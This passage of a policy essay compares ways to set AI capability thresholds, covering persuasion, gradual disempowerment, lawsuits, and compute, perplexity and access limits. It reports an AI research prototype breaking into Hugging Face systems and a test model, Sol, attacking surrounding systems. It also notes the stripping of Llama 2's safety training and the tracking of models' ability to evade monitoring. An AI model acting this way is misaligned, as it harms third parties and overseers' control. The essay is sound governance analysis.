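The last criterion is the biggest obstacle to tracking persuasion, followed by measurability. Like the single-incident condition in the state laws, it favours sudden events. But OpenAI applies it flexibly. The company tracks AI self-improvement, which is neither sudden nor directly harmful, because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" and might be irremediable. One could say the same of a propaganda campaign that helped to end free elections.

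OpenAI also argues that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports standards for labelling the origin of digital content. These measures apply regardless of how persuasive a model is, so no test result would require OpenAI to strengthen them.

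By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model crosses it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm "at severe scale". Because the threshold still requires harm at that scale, adding the category did not settle how to count many small changes in belief. The EU's Code of Practice lists a similar risk. Anthropic left persuasion out of the four risks it wants governments to regulate: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

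### How persuasive the models are

The evidence that AI models can persuade people is now strong. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. A short conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

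That result would not have settled the model's rating under OpenAI's old 2023 framework, because the experiment did not compare the model with human persuaders. The framework set "high" at roughly the 95th percentile of human persuaders, and OpenAI had promised not to release a model that was still rated high after safeguards.

A larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests that a compute threshold would not work well for this ability. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use raised it by up to 27%. With such training, a small open model could match a far larger commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

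Neither study shows how much harm such persuasion causes. Both mainly measured what people said they believed, and people may say they have changed their minds without acting differently. This partly supports OpenAI's decision, since its framework requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm.

A small shift in opinion can still matter in a close election. If 10 million voters use the same assistant and 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, 100,000 people change their votes and the margin changes by 200,000. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 American presidential election. But changing someone's opinion on one policy is much easier than changing their vote, and rival assistants might shift opinion in different directions.

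A manipulated election would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws measure harm in deaths, injuries and property, and an election can be manipulated without any of these. SB 1047 might have covered one under its final category, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, but that category was so vague that a developer would have had trouble knowing what to test for.

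There is also a practical reason to leave persuasion out. A model can use the same ability to talk one person out of a conspiracy theory and another into a scam. A threshold based on persuasion would soon cover every leading model, and the developer would still have the problem of telling good uses from bad ones.

### Harm without a catastrophic event

Some researchers argue that the worst outcomes could come from harms that are individually small. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. Her accumulative scenario goes roughly as follows:

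1. AI causes many separate problems, including manipulation, hacking, mass surveillance, job losses and violations of rights.
2. Each problem makes the others worse. People who no longer trust the news are harder to warn about a cyberattack, for example.
3. Society becomes less able to recover from shocks.
4. A shock that it would once have survived leads to collapse.

A rule based on single incidents would count the final shock if it involved AI in one of the listed ways. It would not count the earlier problems, even though they made the shock so destructive. If the shock was an earthquake or a bank failure, the rule would never apply.

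Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route that needs no shock in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does most of this work, institutions lose less by ignoring people. Changes in one area then spread to others, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence the government. People could lose most of their control over society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

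No capability threshold would detect this, because the outcome depends on how many jobs AI takes over and who benefits. A model that does accounting well would pass every test for dangerous abilities, as would the next hundred models like it.

Critics can dispute this mechanism by pointing to Norway. Its government gets a large share of its income from oil and could run much of the state without taxing wages, yet it still answers to its voters. This suggests that laws, elections and ownership of capital can protect people whom the state doesn't strictly need. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and many governments that became rich on oil before their countries were stable democracies have treated their citizens badly. Norway shows that dependence on workers isn't the only thing that keeps a government accountable, but not that every country's institutions would survive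 the end of that dependence.

Slow change also gives people time to respond, and AI could help them. An assistant loyal to its user might explain how a new law would harm her and help her organise against it. This is a serious objection if people notice the change and still have enough power to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would often prevent people from keeping that power, because a company or country that kept people in charge out of principle might lose to one that didn't.

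Even someone who accepts both arguments should hesitate to include accumulative harm in a capability threshold, because nobody could say which release crossed the line or what a single developer should do about it. OpenAI could delay a model for a year without changing how the economy treats workers. Taxes, competition law and election rules seem better suited to the problem, which gives some support to OpenAI's remark about societal solutions. Still, the arguments show that a company can comply with every catastrophe law while contributing to a very bad outcome.

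### The case for a high bar

People can defend a high bar and still think small harms matter. OpenAI says it set its bar high so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers lesser ones. A safety team that had to assess every harm a chatbot might do would have less time to work on severe risks such as pandemics.

A rare event can also have the higher expected harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of helping somebody start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, five times as many as in the insulin pump example. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected toll is 1,000, which is lower than that of the separate murders. The top of Anthropic's range of estimates for novel weapons was 400 times the bottom, so this comparison could easily go either way.

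A high bar may also have made the laws possible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, found that the states' most ambitious AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 fits this pattern, but its sponsors had dropped much else by the time it passed, including mandatory outside audits and SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Newsom's veto message objected that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and regulated models by their size and cost without considering where people used them. His veto was not based on the bill's definition of harm. It is therefore hard to say how much the single-incident condition helped.

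The defence works only if other laws deal with harm below the threshold. The General Motors ignition switch case is an encouraging precedent. The company fitted millions of cars with a faulty switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. A rule about crashes that kill 50 people would not have applied, because the deaths were spread over many separate crashes. Regulators and courts treated them as the result of one defect, and the company recalled the cars in 2014, compensated victims' families and paid a $900 million penalty. The case also shows that such laws can take effect late, since some of the company's engineers had known about the switch for about a decade.

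### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Recent lawsuits test whether existing law can do the same for AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

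Most of these alleged harms would fall far outside SB 53's definition, because they happened to individual people and because encouraging a suicide is not one of the three kinds of model behavior it covers. The attorneys general can sue over harm to one child without meeting that definition or showing that ChatGPT has a dangerous level of ability. To that extent, the defenders are right that a high threshold leaves room for other laws.

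Companies also stand to lose much more money in the suits than under the catastrophe law, SB 53. California's legislature cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, and $1 million is a small sum for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

But lawsuits come late: the first state suit came more than three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No court has yet decided whether the states' claims are true, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide because suicides usually have several causes. A claim based on misleading advertising also depends on what the company said. If OpenAI had warned parents more clearly, the same conversations might be harder to sue over.

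Private suits alone would probably leave most of the harm uncompensated. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice causes 2,000 deaths in a year, and a court would award $5 million for each. If every family sued and won, the company would pay $10 billion. But many families won't know that the advice contributed to the death. If one family in 50 sues and half of those win, the company pays for 20 deaths, or $100 million, 1% of the total. State attorneys general can close some of this gap by suing on behalf of everyone affected, if they can see the pattern of harm.

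Often only the company can see signs that its users may be at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate isn't evidence that ChatGPT harmed any of them, and ChatGPT may well have helped some. But no hospital or court had comparable information, and SB 53 does not require a developer to report it.

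Political persuasion is even harder for courts to address. A grieving family has a clear injury and may have a record of the conversation, whereas a voter whose opinion a chatbot has slightly shifted has neither and may not know that it shifted. Consumer law may apply to scams, where victims lose money, but it offers little protection against a chatbot that quietly favours one party. Neither the catastrophe laws nor the lawsuits would cover such influence well, even if it became strong enough to decide elections.

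The defence also depends on Congress leaving state law in place. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors originally presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a revised version was one of three serious federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Anthropic goes further, recommending that compliance with a federal law give developers no immunity from state liability claims. If Congress instead passed a bill with a threshold of 50 deaths and blocked such claims, a family that lost one person because of a chatbot could have no law to rely on.

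## Proposals to replace or repair harm-based thresholds

Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed at least six ways to replace harm-based capability thresholds or make up for their failures. Each fixes at least one problem, but the case for the existing thresholds is stronger than a list of their failures suggests.

### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky made that case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. (He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

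The ability named in such a commitment is a tripwire, so the developer doesn't need a complete theory of how AI causes harm and can accept that harm might arise in ways the tripwire doesn't detect. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can also agree on what to do if one does. Sceptics give up very little by signing, since they expect no model to meet the condition.

A commitment also settles the question before a company is under pressure to release a model. Once the model is finished, the company has to weigh its dangers against its value as a product, often when rivals are about to release theirs. OpenAI wrote its "Critical" threshold for hacking 16 months before applying it to Astra, when the company had nothing to lose by being cautious. If a threshold turns out to be badly drawn, the company can revise it.

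These last two advantages conflict. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before releasing a model that fell just short of it. Whatever the company's reasons, a commitment it can rewrite that late doesn't bind it much. One repair would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the revision. The company could still learn from its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen a rule for a model it had already built.

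Another defence of tripwires is that dangerous abilities tend to improve together, so a test for one may give warning of others that nobody thought to test for. But this can also reduce the warning time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers count on milder abilities appearing before the dangerous ones, whereas a single improvement in training could produce both at once.

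A tripwire can also miss a capability that a model has. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish what a model can do, but not what it can't. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo successfully exploited a common kind of memory error 5% of the time. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A developer with a cut-off of 50% would have cleared the model after the first test. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, describes the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped.

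### Whether the idea or its execution is at fault

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether better drafting would be enough to fix companies' thresholds. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded their reasons for each of the 780 scores, along with quotations from the framework.

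Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, such as safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
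| Analysing and evaluating risks, including setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Poor execution explains much of the low scores, since a typical company could triple its score by copying its peers. The gap is widest in governance, where the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. Companies could fix both without any advance in AI research.

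Even the best existing practice scores only 39% in the category that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without defining them measurably. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they concentrate on a few named harms. This suggests that the idea of harm-based thresholds is partly at fault, although Stelling and colleagues note that methods for analysing AI risk are still young.

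The scores measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on which criteria SaferAI chose. SaferAI expects companies to state a maximum likelihood and severity of harm, so a company that deliberately relies on capability thresholds loses marks. Siméon Campos, one of the authors, also led the earlier paper that the criteria come from.

### Risk thresholds

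A limit on risk itself would meet SaferAI's main demand. Koessler and colleagues suggest a possible AI version of aviation's limits, such as barring a model from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They also imagine a company accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon using instructions from its model.

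They recommend using such limits mainly to choose capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the routes by which a model could lead to the harm.
3. Work out at what level of ability the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, with safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back under the limit.

This approach addresses dual use better than a test of ability does, because the estimate includes who will use the model and what safeguards they will face. In the hospital example, the two models that were equally good at hacking would get very different estimates if only one were free to download. The estimate can also cover indirect pathways, but only those someone has thought of.

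The risk is hard to estimate. If an event hasn't happened in $n$ independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing from experience alone that a risk is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 comparable trials without a single case. Airlines accumulate flight-hours quickly, but nobody has a record of 30,000 people trying to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help. The estimates have to come from risk modelling and expert judgement, and in Anthropic's risk reports they spanned a 400-fold range.

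Such wide ranges leave room for manipulation, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. If an estimate is the product of five uncertain factors, a developer that halves each one lowers the total by a factor of 32, though no single change looks outrageous.

Risks also add up across companies. If twelve companies each released four models a year, and each release raised the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the total risk would rise by nearly half a percentage point a year. No single company could keep that total within a limit, which is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate body to set the limit.

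### Compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a much simpler measure, training compute. It is easy to estimate in advance, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. A high threshold also exempts small firms and universities, which can't afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need a closer look.

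Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Meta's small Llama 3 model outperformed Falcon 180B, released less than a year earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute.

The trend since then supports Hooker. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations to reach today would take less than the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ after about 15 months.

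To keep catching that ability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year. After three years it would be 216 times lower and would cover many firms with modest budgets. Hooker suggests adjusting the threshold over time so that it always covers the models that use the most compute. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but models with an ability that caused alarm in 2026 could be unregulated by 2028 only because the leading models used more compute by then.

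Training compute also leaves out some sources of ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that not all uses of compute contribute equally, and that developers add ability after training by giving models tools such as web search. It still says compute has advantages that many other measures lack. The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities rather than a fixed amount of compute, but this requires someone to measure those capabilities.

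On balance, Heim and Koessler's modest case for compute thresholds holds up against Hooker's criticism. It is reasonable to use a compute threshold to decide who has to run tests this year, although the threshold is a poor guide to which models are safe.

### Limits on general capability

A regulator could instead measure a model's ability as a whole, without naming any harm. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* does this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

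$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of the curve. A model far below the difficulty scores near zero, and one far above it scores near 100%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests. *General capability and capabilities generally* objects that the tendency to score well on benchmarks is only a "funhouse mirror" of ability.

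In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using something more basic. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

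$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

so a lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these figures mean that the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people had made some concrete improvement in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

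Harm-based thresholds rely on a list of dangerous abilities, which can miss one that nobody foresaw. For example, OpenAI's tests for hacking could miss a model that weakens encryption through mathematics. A general limit would still apply to that model.

The industry would have to agree on a limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a developer's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he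 doubts it.

Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea but found serious problems with the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures he used appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report:

| Model | Pretraining result | Overall capability score |
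|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also fears that developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

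Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. It compares 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result extends to those companies, especially since developers under a limit would put all their effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

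Developers could also manipulate the measure. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be as capable as any other model, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. Kaplan likewise thinks developers could make their figures worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most measures unless a developer sabotages it, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

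Log-perplexities are hard to compare across companies because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the logarithms for the whole file add up to 1,000. If one company divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would stop its models sooner. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, as long as everyone uses the same test data.

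OpenAI and Anthropic both want to combine several measures. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that progress in monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI, deserve at least as much attention as performance.

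Better measures would not remove the main drawback of a general capability limit, which is that it makes the dual-use problem worse. Such a limit holds back medicine and weapons equally, whereas a harm-based threshold for biology can leave a model's legal and mathematical abilities alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". But as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes, the company has not said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check on monitoring. Those decisions will determine whether the proposal would stop development briefly or for a long time.

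### Regulating the company

All of these measures attach duties to a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching them to the developer instead. The rules would cover a company that, for example, spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators would then examine how the company operates as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and how it decides what to release. Governments already supervise large banks this way, whether or not any particular loan looks dangerous.

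This makes several kinds of evasion harder. A company can keep one model just below a compute threshold, or split an ability between two models, but it can't easily hide a billion dollars of spending. It would also cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out mainly by a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A duty to monitor all risky tests would have applied regardless of the prototype's rating. SaferAI's results also offer some support, since governance is the area where companies could improve most using existing methods.

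The proposal works least well for small developers. Training DeepSeek's V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but it is far below $1 billion. A firm that copies a stronger model through distillation may need even less. Spending is also only a proxy for danger, so a company that spends heavily on harmless products would face the same supervision as one that trains the most capable models.

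Company-level rules don't remove the need for thresholds. A supervisor who inspects OpenAI still has to decide which models need stronger security, and a general instruction to be careful gives little guidance on that. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is better for deciding which companies to supervise than what those companies should do.

### Controlling who gets which abilities

Trusted access, as in OpenAI's restricted release of Astra, applies end-user controls like those on spyware to a service that a company runs. The company has an advantage over an exporter because it can monitor how a customer uses the model and cut off access, while an exporter has little control over goods after they leave the country.

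*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes the most ambitious version, with three tiers of access that would apply to everyone. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, researchers and businesses would have to register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable. Regulators or a standards body would assess each system on four criteria, which are its ability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its stated use and safety record. They would then assign it to the highest tier that any of the criteria indicates, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by describing it as a homework tutor.

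That rule prevents an obvious kind of evasion but fits general-purpose AI badly. A leading model belongs in the top tier because of its abilities in biology or hacking, but most people want it for letters, spreadsheets and homework. Under the three tiers, they would lose access to the whole model. Anthropic and OpenAI instead restrict particular abilities, which leaves ordinary users with most of the product. Their filters make mistakes, but those mistakes are a much smaller burden than vetting everyone who wants help with everyday tasks.

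Of all the alternatives, trusted access deals most directly with dual use, because a model can help a hospital's security staff while refusing the same request from a criminal. Its weakness is that vetted users can be careless or dishonest. Suppose a programme admits 5,000 organisations with 20 accounts each. If one account in 10,000 is stolen or misused each year, ten people a year would get abilities the programme was meant to deny them. The programme would still greatly reduce misuse, but that won't be enough if a single case could be catastrophic.

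Trusted access also requires the developer to keep control of the weights. MAIAM cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model, for under $200 of computing. Tests of the original model are weak evidence about such altered copies, and no company can cut off access to them.

### Strengthening defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the search for a safe model is partly a mistake. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email may be an ordinary request to look at an invoice. A model asked to write it can't tell whether the attachment will be an invoice or a virus, because the request doesn't include that information. An email filter can scan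 the attachment, so it is a better place for the defence.

These defences work however an attack began. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer got help from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. Such defences also cover the indirect pathways that a test of one model misses, provided the separate steps eventually pass through the same checkpoint. Britain's cybersecurity agency found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

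The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for the essay's argument, because no criminal supplied the harmful context. In OpenAI's later test modelled on it, Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did. The setting was the same, so the difference must come from the models. The instructions and software around a model also made a large difference, so safety seems to depend on both the model and what surrounds it. The essay's title is too strong if it is taken to mean that models don't matter.

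External defences also take time and money, often from people who had no say in the model's release. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it is released. Some harms have no good checkpoint, such as poisoning with a substance made from unregulated ingredients. Many governments are also poorly prepared. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

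Narayanan and Kapoor still think testing models is useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. A capability threshold could serve this purpose even if it never blocked a release. When a model crossed it, the developer would tell hospitals, software makers or DNA suppliers what to prepare for, and give them access to the model first.

### The alternatives compared

The table compares the proposals on four failures. Evasion here means complying with the rule while keeping the dangerous ability or making it available.

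| | Dual use | Indirect pathways | Measurement | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based capability threshold | Can't separate good uses from bad | Misses harm spread over several models or small steps | Shows what a model can do, not what it can't | Companies can reword their own thresholds |
| Risk threshold | Better, since estimates include users and safeguards | Covers the routes that somebody has thought of | Very hard for rare events | Small changes to several guesses add up |
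| Compute threshold | Ignores use | Ignores routes to harm | Easy, but a given ability needs about six times less compute each year | Distillation and better training methods |
| General capability limit | Worse, since it also holds back harmless abilities | Covers unforeseen abilities, but not several weaker models used together | Perplexity leaves out later training | Developers can worsen their scores on purpose |
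| Regulating the company | Leaves the problem to the company and its supervisor | Covers a company's models together, but not other companies' models | Spending is easy to audit but a rough guide to danger | Hard for large companies, though small ones fall outside |
| Trusted access | Best, since it depends on who the user is and why they ask | Misses harmless-looking steps that need no special access | Requires checks on identity and purpose | Stolen accounts and downloadable models |
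| Defences outside the model | Good, since they target harmful acts | Good where the steps meet at a checkpoint | Doesn't require a score for each model | Attackers look for targets with weak defences |
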